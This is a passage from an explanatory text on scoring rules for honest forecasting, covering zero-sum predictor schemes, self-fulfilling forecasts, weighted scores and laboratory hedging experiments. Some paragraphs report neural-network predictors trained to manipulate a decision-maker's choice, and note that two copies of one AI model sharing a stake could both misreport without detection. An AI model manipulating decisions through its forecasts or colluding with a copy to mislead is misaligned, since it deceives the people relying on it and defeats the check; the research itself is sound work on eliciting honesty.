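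The company also needs a way to choose when the forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main version, it uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose predictor B is honest in the earlier case, where solar has a 0.5 chance of profit and wind a 0.25 chance.

| Predictor A's forecasts | Company chooses | A's expected score | B's expected score | A's expected pay |
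|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar 0.50, wind 0.25 | Solar | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Solar 0.20, wind 0.25 | Solar | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Solar 0.50, wind 0.60 | Wind | 0.69 | 0.81 | −0.12 |

The lie that worked for a lone expert now fails, because the company still has B's honest forecast for solar. If both predictors said 0.2 for solar, either could earn 0.09 by switching to the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company gets its best action and both predictors report honestly about that action. Among rules that treat outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only those with payments of this zero-sum kind can achieve this. (A constant added to both payments makes no difference.)

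Predictors have less incentive to be honest about actions the company doesn't take. A predictor loses nothing by giving a moderately wrong forecast for such an action, though a very wrong one gives the rival an opportunity. If the company wants honest forecasts for several actions, it can choose among them at random. It can limit the draw to actions it would be willing to take, which the scheme of Chen and colleagues doesn't allow.

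Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker favoured the actions that looked best according to these forecasts. Hudson designed the training so that the networks could raise their scores by influencing the choice. Networks trained only on their own scores became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved, as did the decision-maker's results.

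In a second test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training against a slightly different version of the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Training against an identical copy did no better than removing the reward. Hudson suggests that the slightly different version did better because it led the decision-maker to try more actions. These results show that the incentive can work in training, but the environment was tiny and the manipulation was built in.

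The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and it can fail if one knows more than the other. Suppose both know that solar has a 0.5 chance of profit. A knows that wind has only a 0.1 chance, but B thinks it has 0.4. The company averages the two forecasts for each action, a rule that Hudson also proves sound for two equally informed predictors. A reports 0 for solar and 0.12 for wind. The averages are 0.25 for solar and 0.26 for wind, so the company chooses wind. A expects to earn about 0.09 because its forecast for wind is far better than B's, but the company gets a 0.1 chance of profit instead of 0.5.

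Using the more favourable forecast blocks this trick, but it lets an overly optimistic predictor mislead the company. If B mistakenly gave wind 0.6, the company would choose wind, and A would have no reason to prevent this. Hudson regards the assumption as less worrying when both predictors are parts of one AI model, and notes that the networks stayed honest in tests where their forecasts differed. There is still no theorem for predictors with different information.

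Hudson and colleagues make the same assumption when they have experts compete over which outcomes to distinguish. One expert proposes a grouping of the outcomes, and the other may split it further. They compete for up to a point or two on simplicity, but if the split changes the decision, the second expert takes an extra four points from the first. In the software example, an expert who merged minor and major failures would lose those four points if the other separated them and the manager then returned to the old system. The best proposal is therefore the simplest grouping for which no further split would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment to a single expert can elicit this grouping in general. Merging everything is sometimes the right answer, and the manager can't tell when.

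Zero-sum scoring offers limited protection against a predictor with a stake in the decision. To get wind chosen over solar, A has to report slightly more than 0.5 for wind, and it loses 0.25², or about 0.06, by doing so. The lie is worthwhile if A's stake is 0.1, but not if it is 0.05. If the two options had chances of 0.5 and 0.4, A would lose only 0.01. The protection is therefore weakest when the options are close, which is also when a wrong choice does least harm. The company can again deduct a stake it knows about.

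A stake that both predictors share is harder to detect. If each would gain 0.1 from wind, both can report just under 0.25 for solar. Neither wants to be the only one to report the truth about solar, because it would gain only about 0.06 and lose the 0.1. Their forecasts agree, they lose nothing by lying, and the company has no sign that anything is wrong. Two copies of the same AI model could easily share a stake, and they are also the predictors that best fit Hudson's assumption about knowledge.

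### Forecasts that change their own outcome

So far a forecast has affected the outcome only by changing which action the decision-maker takes. People may also react to it directly, and then there may be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues use a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Policymakers impose distancing if the forecast probability of an outbreak is above one half. No forecast is then correct, because the true probability is zero if the forecast is above one half and one otherwise.

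Forecasting the outcome under each policy separately solves the problem. A large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements remain true whatever the policymakers then do. Boeken and colleagues show more generally that, if we know only which variables influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. Separate forecasts for each policy would not be enough if people also stayed at home because they had read the forecast.

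Even when a correct forecast exists, an ordinary scoring rule may not reward it. Boeken and colleagues prove that if people may react to the forecast in any way, no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes between forecasts in the usual way is reliably proper, even for the action people actually take. In the worst cases, people respond to every nearly correct forecast by doing something hard to predict. The forecaster then scores better with a forecast that is wrong about both the action they take and the actions they don't take.

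They propose scoring the forecaster only on the gap between the forecast and the truth. An ordinary quadratic score also penalizes her for the unpredictability of the outcome, which is why the expert preferred wind to solar. Removing that part takes away the preference. The decision-maker doesn't know how unpredictable the outcome is, but can estimate it if the same action produces several outcomes under the same forecast. If an event happens in a fraction h of n cases and the forecast was f, the penalty is

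(h − f)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in h. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and the event happens in 6 of 10 cases. The squared error is 0.01 and the correction is about 0.027, so the forecaster receives a bonus of 0.017. Over many repetitions, the penalty for a correct forecast averages zero, however unpredictable the event is. The method requires at least two cases for each action that people take, so it could suit a treatment that a hospital gives to many patients, but not a decision to build one wind farm.

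This makes the forecaster indifferent between actions. If she would gain anything from wind, she can understate solar's chances, give an honest forecast for wind and incur no expected penalty. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a lone expert has a preference of about 0.06 for wind, so a stake in solar larger than that keeps her honest about which option is better. Under the corrected score, even the smallest stake in either option determines which one she favours. The method therefore depends more than the others on the forecaster having no stake, unless the decision-maker deducts it or chooses the action without regard to her report.

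Some forecasts cause themselves to come true. If a respected analyst says that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, although it would have survived had she said it was sound. Either forecast would then be correct, so a scoring rule for accuracy would give both the same score. If she has bet against the bank, she will predict its failure without losing any accuracy.

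## Paying more in some outcomes on purpose

So far, pay has been worth more to the analyst in some worlds than in others because of her own circumstances, and the investor has had to discover this difference or work around it. He can also create the difference by multiplying her score by a larger number in some of those worlds. If she is risk-neutral and has no other stake, tripling her score when the project fails has the same effect as if pay were worth three times as much to her then. She reports the tilted probability, with the investor's multipliers, or *weights*, in place of m.

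Statisticians reached the same formula while studying how to evaluate forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, set out a 2011 result by Gneiting and Ranjan for quantities such as temperature, which can take any value in a range. Let g(y) be the true density, which describes how probability is spread over the values y, and let someone multiply a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the value that occurs. The forecast with the best expected score is then

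f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫w(z)g(z)dz.

This is the tilted probability again, with an integral instead of the sum. Lerch and colleagues treat it as a warning, because people often weight scores this way without meaning to.

### Judging forecasters only on disasters

In the most common case, the public checks forecasts only after a disaster. The weight is then one if the disaster happens and zero if it doesn't, so a forecaster does best by predicting disaster with certainty, whatever she believes. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. One of their examples is the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in a trial over the failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

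They also ran a simulation with two forecasters. One makes the best forecast that the available information allows, and the other, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to it every time. Over 10,000 observations, the good forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Over the highest 5% of observations, the extremist does better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Very high observations are partly luck, so even the best forecast tends to be too low for them. The extremist loses this advantage when the outcome is easy to predict, because luck then plays little part.

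Choosing the cases in some other way doesn't necessarily help. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall forecasting systems, A and B, on heavy rain only. If the agency counts the hours in which at least 20 mm fell, B's developers should forecast the rainfall they would expect given that at least 20 mm falls. If it counts the hours in which either system forecast at least 20 mm, they can forecast 20 mm whenever they expect that number to score better than A's forecast. If it counts only the hours in which A forecast at least 20 mm, A's developers can cap its forecasts at 19.9 mm, which leaves no hours to compare.

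The tilt arises even when no one is scheming. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, fitted a statistical model to wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, giving more weight to errors on windy days. On the windiest tenth of days, its forecasts scored 26% better than those of a model fitted without weights. But it predicted strong winds far too often, and its forecasts of whether they would occur scored 18% worse. Fitting to the weighted score pulled the model towards the tilted distribution, as the formula predicts.

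### Choosing the weights

An investor who knows about the tilt can choose weights that produce the tilt he wants. Suppose the project needs a permit, and he wants to know how likely it is to succeed if it gets one. The analyst believes there is a 0.3 probability that the project gets the permit and succeeds, a 0.1 probability that it gets the permit and fails, and a 0.6 probability that it gets no permit. If he pays her according to her score when the permit arrives and nothing otherwise, the weights are one, one and zero. Her best report is then 0.75 for success, 0.25 for failure and zero for no permit. The 0.75 is her conditional probability of success given a permit.

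Gamblers call this arrangement a called-off bet, in which the bookmaker returns the stakes if the condition fails. Tsakas's proxy method uses one by paying for a forecast only if the husband recovers. A called-off bet makes the analyst's feelings about losing the permit irrelevant, but pay must still be worth the same to her in success as in failure.

The zero weight also leaves the analyst with no incentive to report how likely the permit is. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, solve this by adding a separate proper score for the probability of the condition. The incentive to forecast success accurately also shrinks when the permit is unlikely. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum of 100, an error of 0.1 in the probability of success lowers her expected score by 1 point without the weighting. With it, the expected loss is 0.4 points if she gives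 the permit a probability of 0.4, and only 0.01 points if she gives it a probability of 0.01.

Weights can also cancel a stake that the investor already knows. If pay is worth mᵢ to the forecaster in world i, he multiplies her score there by 1/mᵢ, so that she reports her belief. The paralysed man's wife values money 81 times as much if he recovers, so an experimenter could get her true belief, 0.10, by paying her 81 times as much if he doesn't. But as Tsakas points out, anyone who corrects for a stake using the wrong values will get the wrong belief. If money were worth only 40 times as much to her after a recovery, the same payments would lead her to report about 0.05.

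The same idea can work with lottery tickets. The agent with logarithmic utility will have 400 if an event happens and 100 if it doesn't, so a prize of 400 in the first case and 100 in the second would double her wealth in either. Doubling always adds the same amount to her utility, so she reports honestly whatever probability she assigns to the event.

Weighting in advance has a practical advantage over correcting the report afterwards. Without the weights, the wife would report 0.988 if she believed 0.5 and 0.992 if she believed 0.6. If reports are rounded to whole percentages, both become 99%, and it is then impossible to calculate which of the two she believed.

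A designer might therefore use large weights to spread out probabilities that would otherwise be too small to report accurately. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. If the investor pays 999 times as much for the same score when the disaster happens, the analyst does best by reporting odds of 1 to 1.

| True belief | Honest report, to the nearest 0.01 | Report with a weight of 999 |
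|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If she reports 0.51 instead of 0.50, the investor divides the odds by 999 and recovers a belief of 0.00104, 4% too high. In an honest report, the same 0.01 error would turn 0.001 into 0.011, eleven times her actual belief. The drawback is that larger probabilities all produce reports close to one.

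### What a known weight can add

One objection is that if the investor knows the weights, and none of them is zero, he can recover the analyst's belief from a tilted report or convert an honest report into a tilted one. An analyst who reasons perfectly and can report as many digits as she likes therefore gives him the same information with either kind of report.

The objection extends to incentives. Holzmann and Klar prove that a weighted score becomes proper again if the evaluator tilts the forecast before scoring it. The analyst reports r, the investor computes the tilted version r_w with his own weights, and he pays

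w(x) × S(r_w, x)

when world x comes about. Honesty is now her best strategy, and for any given belief she receives the same payments as she would for working out the tilted report herself. So paying more in some outcomes never requires a dishonest report. Any advantage of the tilted report over an honest one has to come from limited precision, limited effort, or weights that the forecaster knows better than the designer does.

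Limited precision gives the tilted report an advantage only if the error arises when the analyst writes her answer down. If she misjudges the risk itself as 0.011 instead of 0.001, she reports 0.92 under a weight of 999, and the investor converts that back to 0.011. He could avoid rounding more easily by asking her for odds, or for a chance in the form "1 in 1,000". A person would also have to calculate the tilted report, and her mistakes could easily be larger than the rounding error she avoids.

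Limited effort is a better reason for the weights, though not for the tilted report. Under the ordinary quadratic rule with a maximum of 100, an analyst who mistakes a risk of 0.001 for one of 0.002 loses an average of 0.0001 points out of expected pay of 99.9. That is too little to justify spending an hour finding out which is right. With a weight of 999 on the disaster, and payments scaled to keep her average pay the same, the same mistake loses her an average of 3.7 points.

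To achieve this, the investor has to pay her about 50 in an ordinary year and about 50,000 in a disaster. He may not be able to afford that, and a risk-averse analyst would no longer respond to the weights as intended. She would also have a strong reason to want the disaster, which is dangerous if she can help cause it. Liu and Saona cap the payment in every world because a cap on the average alone would allow enormous payments in unlikely worlds. If no payment may exceed 100, the weighted rule pays at most about 0.1 when there is no disaster, and she loses 0.0056 points through the confusion. That is 56 times the ordinary penalty but still too small to motivate anyone.

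Changing the weights also doesn't make rare events more frequent. At a risk of 0.001, a thousand forecasts produce one event on average, so it takes thousands of cases to tell a good forecaster from one who doubles every risk. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which simulates events of this probability with up to 20,000 cases, recommends checking whether a scoring rule could distinguish the forecasts before any results arrive.

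The remaining possibility is that the forecaster knows the weights better than the designer. Suppose a city is considering a flood barrier. The barrier wastes 1 million if no flood comes. If one does, it saves an amount that depends on the water's height, which engineers can measure afterwards whether or not the city builds. The forecaster gives a flood a probability of 0.02 and expects the barrier to save 60 million if there is one. The city wrongly expects it to save 40 million.

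If the expert honestly reports 0.02, the city compares 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 with 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 and decides not to build. Now suppose the city multiplies her score by the measured saving, in millions, if a flood comes and by 1 if it doesn't. She expects a saving of 60, so she reports (0.02 × 60)/(0.02 × 60 + 0.98 × 1), or about 0.55. The city can't convert this report back into a probability, because it doesn't know that she used 60, but it can still decide to build, because a report above one half means that the barrier is worth building.

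Here the tilted report includes information about the saving, which an honest probability leaves out. The city could have learned more by asking her separately about the chance of a flood and the saving. The weighted question is useful mainly when the saving is hard to define in advance but easy to measure later, or when a single number has to summarise many possible floods. In either case, the expert must not have a stake in whether the city builds.

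### Concentrating the reward near a decision

An investor who cares only about part of the probability scale can also concentrate the reward there without giving the forecaster a reason to misreport. Merkle and Steyvers explain how in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, using a result by Schervish. Any proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of simple rules, each belonging to a decision-maker who acts if the probability exceeds some threshold t. The penalty is t if the forecast makes him act needlessly and 1 − t if it makes him miss the event. Weighting every threshold equally produces the quadratic rule, while giving more weight to thresholds near 0.2 penalizes errors there more heavily, and honesty remains the best strategy.

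Suppose the investor approves a project if the analyst reports a risk of failure below 0.2, and the scoring rule puts all its weight on that threshold. The analyst loses 80 points if she reports a lower risk and the project fails, and 20 if she reports a higher risk and it succeeds. If she believes the risk is 0.3, she loses 24 points on average by reporting a number below 0.2 and 14 by telling the truth. The difference of 10 points is ten times the penalty for the same lie under the quadratic rule. If approval is worth 5 points to her, she will hide risks of up to 0.25, compared with about 0.42 under the quadratic rule.

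In exchange, the investor loses detail, because this rule pays the same for reports of 0.3 and 0.9. Spreading the weight slightly around the threshold makes the rule strictly proper but barely changes the incentive far from it. Merkle and Steyvers call such rules "practically non-strict". One of their examples, centred on 0.25, gives almost the same score to forecasters who always say 0.5 and those who always say 0.85.

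The scoring rule can also change who looks like a good forecaster. Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people on 21 questions about world events. The person who ranked first under a rule that emphasised high probabilities ranked sixth under the quadratic rule. In a larger comparison, the average forecast beat 519 of 624 individuals under the quadratic rule, but only 333 under a rule that punished missed events severely. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change and poor at predicting upheavals. Merkle and Steyvers recommend first deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed event, since that choice usually matters more than the exact shape of the rule.

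*Tailored scoring rules for probabilities* (Johnstone, Jose and Winkler, 2011) fits the scoring rule to the decision-maker's utility, so that the expert earns more for sharp forecasts where they are worth more to the decision-maker. This suits an investor with a well-defined profit. Merkle and Steyvers object that the approach is too demanding when several people use the same forecast, or when the decision-maker can't say in advance what each action would be worth.

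A related method is for experts who want to influence the decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a city that spends more on flood defences the higher its experts put the risk. Some experts may have ties to builders, and others may own land that a barrier would spoil. The city knows only an upper limit on the total size of these interests, so it can't deduct them as Boutilier proposes. The city's payment rule concentrates the reward where spending responds most sharply to the reports.

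As in Cowgill's result, some manipulation always remains if the decision depends on the reports, and Wüthrich and colleagues calculate how much. When spending rises linearly with the average report, the unavoidable error in spending grows with the square of the slope and shrinks as the budget or the number of experts grows. Their scheme's error is close to this minimum. Adding experts costs less than enlarging the budget, but if the budget stays fixed, each expert has less reason to do research. If the experts' interest comes from an outsider's bribes instead, a large enough budget makes bribery unprofitable, and the decision can then be exactly right.

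### Emphasising extremes without the dilemma

The *continuous ranked probability score* is the usual proper rule for a quantity such as wind speed. It takes the forecast probability that the wind will stay below each possible speed, applies the quadratic penalty to each one, and adds up the penalties. A *threshold-weighted* version counts only the speeds above some limit. The weight depends on the speed each question asks about, not on the speed that occurs, so the forecaster still loses points for predicting storms on calm days and the dilemma disappears. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist's penalty under this rule is 0.575, compared with 0.018 for the good forecaster.

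*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) contrasts the threshold-weighted score with Holzmann and Klar's repaired outcome-weighted score. With a weight of one above a limit and zero below it, the repaired score measures how well a forecaster predicts a storm's strength, given that a storm occurs. The threshold-weighted score also measures how well she predicts whether a storm will occur, which is usually what a user needs.

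A perfect forecaster would give the same forecast under the weighted and unweighted scores, since both are proper. A simple statistical model can't fit everything, so the weights influence which errors it makes. Wessel and colleagues trained their wind model on the threshold-weighted score, which improved its forecasts of the strongest tenth of winds by about 1.3% on that score but made its forecasts over all wind speeds up to 3.6% worse. Adding the ordinary score to the weighted one kept most of the gain and more than halved the loss. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) uses the same kind of mixture, which remains strictly proper. With records from only a few stations, Wessel and colleagues found no consistent improvement in the weighted score.

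It is less clear that weighting helps identify the better of two forecasters. In simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on unweighted ones, even for extreme outcomes. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting is useful when a forecast is good in the region of interest and bad elsewhere, a case those simulations didn't include. This seems right, but it means that a user should choose weights because he doesn't care about other outcomes, not in the hope of learning more from the same data. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) adds that forecasts that disagree about the most extreme outcomes can have almost identical expected scores under a proper scoring rule.

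### Paying for effort

Deliberately unequal payments are most clearly useful for getting the analyst to do research in the first place. The best capped rule that Li and colleagues find for a risk-neutral analyst pays according to which side of the prior her report is on, as does Liu and Saona's rule for a risk-averse analyst. Under Li and colleagues' rule, her expected pay is a V-shaped function of her belief, lowest at the prior.

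Suppose the prior risk of failure is 0.2 and research will move it to either 0.3 or 0.1, with equal probability. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of 100, doing the research raises the forecaster's expected pay by 1 point. A V-shaped rule pays her 100 if she says the risk is above 0.2 and the project fails, 25 if she says it is below 0.2 and the project succeeds, and nothing if she is wrong. Without research she expects 20 whichever she says. With research she expects 30 half the time and 22.5 the other half, which averages 26.25, a gain of 6.25.

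This rule is the crude contract that pays for naming the likelier outcome, except that it pays four times as much for being right about failure as for being right about success. The weight of four turns the prior of 0.2 into 0.5, so the dividing line between naming success and naming failure sits at the analyst's prior, where research will move her belief to one side or the other. By the same reasoning, a disaster with a prior of 0.001 gets a weight of 999. The best honest rule for encouraging research therefore uses the same weights that would magnify a rare outcome, without requiring the analyst to report a tilted number.

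The investor needs to know only the prior, not how much the research might reveal. Adding a small amount of a strictly proper score would also give the analyst a reason to report her exact belief. If the investor gets the prior wrong, one answer may pay her best whatever the research shows, and then she has no reason to do the research. When the prior is unknown, Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule is a reasonable choice, because its guaranteed incentive is within a constant factor of the best any single rule can offer.

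A V-shaped rule also gives her no reason to continue once her belief has moved. If the first round of research raises the risk to 0.3, a second round that could move it to 0.25 or 0.35 wouldn't change her answer or her expected pay. In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) study forecasters who can keep gathering evidence, with a cap on expected pay instead of on every payment. They find that rules that reward small improvements at every belief do better in this setting. The quadratic rule is the best smooth rule for a broad class of such problems. For someone who estimates a coin's bias from repeated tosses, the best smooth rule is the logarithmic one, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her losses under that rule have no limit, so an investor who needs to cap every payment cannot use it.

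## Laboratory experiments on stakes and hedging

The calculations so far assume that a forecaster works out which report pays her best and gives it. People may overlook the chance to hedge, or may care about something other than the pay. Experimenters can test the assumption by asking participants about events whose probabilities everyone can calculate, such as dice rolls, and giving some of them a stake in the result.

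### Dice rolls with a bonus attached

Armantier and Treich ran the most direct test in June 2009 in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, partly because the exchange rate there let them offer large rewards. They split 301 current or former university students into seven groups. Each participant considered 30 events involving a roll of two ten-sided dice. For each event, the participant picked one row from a table of 149 pairs of payments, one due if the event happened and the other if it didn't. The pairs came from the quadratic rule, so every row corresponded to a reported probability, though the instructions never mentioned probability. The experimenters then drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone in the session according to the row they had picked for that event.

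The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Two groups faced the same table but received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Two others received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, for a return of two or four times the stake. A sixth group had every payment multiplied by ten, so its maximum was slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. The last group saw the same high payments but knew it would get a flat 3,000 francs whatever it chose.

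Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's answers. The table below shows the typical reports these curves imply for the ten simplest events. The last two columns show the probability at which each group's reports were accurate and the theoretical prediction for that probability.

| Group | Report when the truth is 0.25 | Report when the truth is 0.80 | Accurate at | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
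| Control | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Bonus of 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Bonus of 8,000 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.39 | nowhere |
| Bet returning double | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bet returning fourfold | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Payments ten times higher | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hypothetical payments | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.50 | no prediction |

The control group's reports leaned towards one half, as risk aversion predicts. A bonus lowered the reports for likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them further, so people did use the scoring rule as insurance. But they hedged less than the theory predicts, and hardly at all for unlikely events. The larger bonus would lead an agent with logarithmic utility and no other money to cut her report from 0.70 to 0.52 for the 0.80 event, and from 0.34 to 0.13 for the 0.25 event.

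One possible reason is that lowering an already low report provides little extra insurance. Someone who reports 0.34 already receives almost the maximum payment if the event doesn't happen, and lowering the report to 0.13 would add only about 400 francs to that payment. Lowering a report from 0.70 to 0.52 would add about 870.

Correcting a report for a known stake can make it less accurate if the forecaster doesn't behave as theory predicts. An investor who knew about the bonus of 8,000 francs, assumed logarithmic utility and saw a report of 0.32 would infer a belief of 0.57. The true probability was 0.25, so the uncorrected report was much closer.

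The groups that could bet also partly hedged. They bet more on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than the control group did, and larger bets were associated with larger errors in the reports. In theory, reports should stay constant over a wide range of probabilities. The actual reports responded less to the true probability but still rose with it, so the side bet made them less informative but not useless. Participants also bet something on unlikely events and held something back on very likely ones, which the theory doesn't predict.

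Raising the payments tenfold had a larger effect than either bonus. Two of the ten simplest events had a probability of 3% or 5%, so an honest participant would have given two reports below 7%. The control group averaged about one report below 7% or above 93% per participant, and the highly paid group gave almost none. This fits people whose relative risk aversion rises with income.

The group with hypothetical payments came closest to the true probabilities on average, but its answers were more erratic. Its members put neighbouring events in the wrong order 1.7 times in a series of ten, compared with 1.1 times in the control group. Armantier and Treich suggest that unpaid answers may be preferable for someone who can tolerate noise to get less bias. That seems reasonable for dice, where anyone can calculate the answer, but less reasonable when the forecaster has to do research.

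The experiment also found a bias unrelated to stakes. Each probability appeared in three forms: a simple range of numbers, a range for the sum of two dice, and a pair of ranges with a coin toss deciding between them. Expected utility theory gives no reason for the form to matter. Yet when the control group had to work with sums, its typical report for a probability of 0.80 fell from 0.74 to 0.68, a slightly larger drop than the smaller bonus caused. Someone who sees only the reports could therefore mistake the effect of harder arithmetic for the effect of a stake. The bias also complicates correcting reports with a curve from dice questions, since the same person's curve would depend on which dice questions the experimenter asked.

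### When people notice the hedge

The participants in Ouagadougou saw both of their possible payments for every event. In many experiments the hedge is harder to spot, because people play a game and separately forecast what the other players will do. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) compared paying for both tasks with paying for one chosen at random, which in theory removes the opportunity to hedge.

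Their first game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first player can defect, which gives both players 10, or cooperate. If she cooperates, the second player can cooperate too, which gives each of them 14, or defect, which gives him 17 and leaves her with 7. Participants sat in groups of ten. They first chose what to do as second player, then guessed how many of the other nine would cooperate in that role, and finally chose what to do as first player. A first player who cooperates does badly if few of the others cooperate as second player. If both the guess and the first-player choice pay, she can insure herself by guessing a lower number than she believes.

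Participants do not seem to have hedged between the two tasks. Sixteen of the 30 people who were paid for both tasks cooperated as first players, against 17 of the 30 who were paid for only one. These cooperators' guesses averaged 6.13 and 6.18, respectively. In a questionnaire afterwards, no participant mentioned hedging between the tasks, although several said they had guessed a less extreme number than they believed to reduce the risk in the guess itself.

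The samples were so small that a shift of about one person in nine could have gone undetected. The incentive to hedge was also weak, since a moderately risk-averse player would gain from hedging only if her belief fell within a narrow range.

The 2008 working-paper version of *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, by Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, also presented the problem as an investment. Thirty-eight people chose between a guaranteed 10 and a stock picked at random from nine, which would pay 14 if it did well and 7 if it did badly. Each stock had a 51% chance of doing well, and participants also guessed how many of the nine would do well. Five was the best guess, but an investor could cheaply insure against her stock doing badly by guessing four. Only two of the 25 investors did this, while four guessed six, which provides no insurance.

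The published version adds a game that makes the hedge obvious. Two players each choose X or Y and win only if their choices differ, in which case the one who chose X gets 16 and the other gets 14. Each player also guesses the other's choice and can earn up to 15 for the guess. If both tasks pay, a player who chooses X can guarantee herself 15 or 16 by guessing X, whereas guessing Y would give her either 31 or nothing.

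This time, 13 of the 40 people paid for both tasks made choices that fit a hedge, compared with 12 of the 74 paid for one. That difference is only just significant, but the groups' questionnaire answers differed more clearly. Fifteen of the 40, including 11 of the 13 apparent hedgers, explained how the hedge worked, compared with two of the 74.

Several of the people who understood the hedge didn't use it. They expected most of the others to choose X for safety, so they chose Y and guessed X, hoping for 29. The payment for guessing had changed the game even for players who didn't hedge, and an experimenter who looked only for hedgers would miss this.

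Paying for one task at random did not remove every hedge-like choice either. A few participants wanted to be right in exactly one task so that they would have a known 50% chance of being paid. An expected utility maximiser has no reason to do this, but someone who dislikes unknown odds might.

Blanco and colleagues also tried a version with an explicitly safe guess, which paid less than hedging would have. Many people took the safe guess, and hedging almost disappeared. Participants may have stopped looking once they found an easy way to avoid risk. If so, how a forecaster responds to a stake depends partly on which kinds of protection are easy to see.

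These results suggest that hedging is not a problem in many ordinary forecasting experiments. Blanco and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair, which compared people trading an asset in a laboratory market with observers who only forecast its value. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, even though the traders stood to gain or lose money on the asset.

### Lottery tickets in practice

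In theory, paying in lottery tickets removes the pull towards one half that risk aversion causes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it does. They told undergraduates in Pittsburgh the chance, for example 8 in 10, that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that chance. The report determined their chance of winning $8. The instructions said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, and the screen showed the chance of winning with either urn for each possible report.

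Participants still reported some other number 41.5% of the time. They did so more often when the true chance was not one half, and their errors then went towards one half more often than towards the nearer extreme. Danz and colleagues varied how much participants knew about the payments:

| What participants knew about their chances of winning | False reports |
|---|---|
| Shown for every possible report | 41.5% |
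| Shown, with a calculator that combined them into one overall chance | 32.5% |
| Not shown | 21.7% |
| Learned from feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% |
| Learned from feedback, last two rounds | 34.2% |

The payments themselves seem to have led people to misreport their beliefs. When the chance of red is 0.8, someone who reports it honestly wins the prize 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Someone who reports 0.7 instead wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. People who look at the two cases separately may accept a loss of five percentage points in one for a gain of 15 in the other, although the first case is four times as likely. One participant described staying close to 50–50 because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize, and added, "When I felt daring, I would move my guesses a little bit".

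Danz and colleagues also measured participants' attitudes to risk and found that these did not predict who misreported. The participants had no outside stake, and hedging could only reduce their overall chance of winning. Yet many evened out their chances across the two worlds, much as a risk-averse person does with money.

Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. Men entered more often whether or not participants could see the details of the payment rule. When the details were hidden, men were more overconfident than women about their ranking, which helped to explain the gap in entry, as in the original experiment. Showing the details removed the difference in reported confidence, and confidence no longer seemed to explain any of the gap.

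In a follow-up, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This shows that the analysis was sound, but not that new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a test on new participants, using the odds of the British National Lottery, but only eight of the planned 140 took part.

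The main contrary evidence comes from Healy and Kagel, who found very low rates of misreporting on easy questions with the same kind of payment. They attribute false reports on hard questions to confusion and mistakes. When they repeated the experiment by Danz and colleagues, the results depended on how the screen was designed. Most of their participants told the truth even under a rule that did not reward it.

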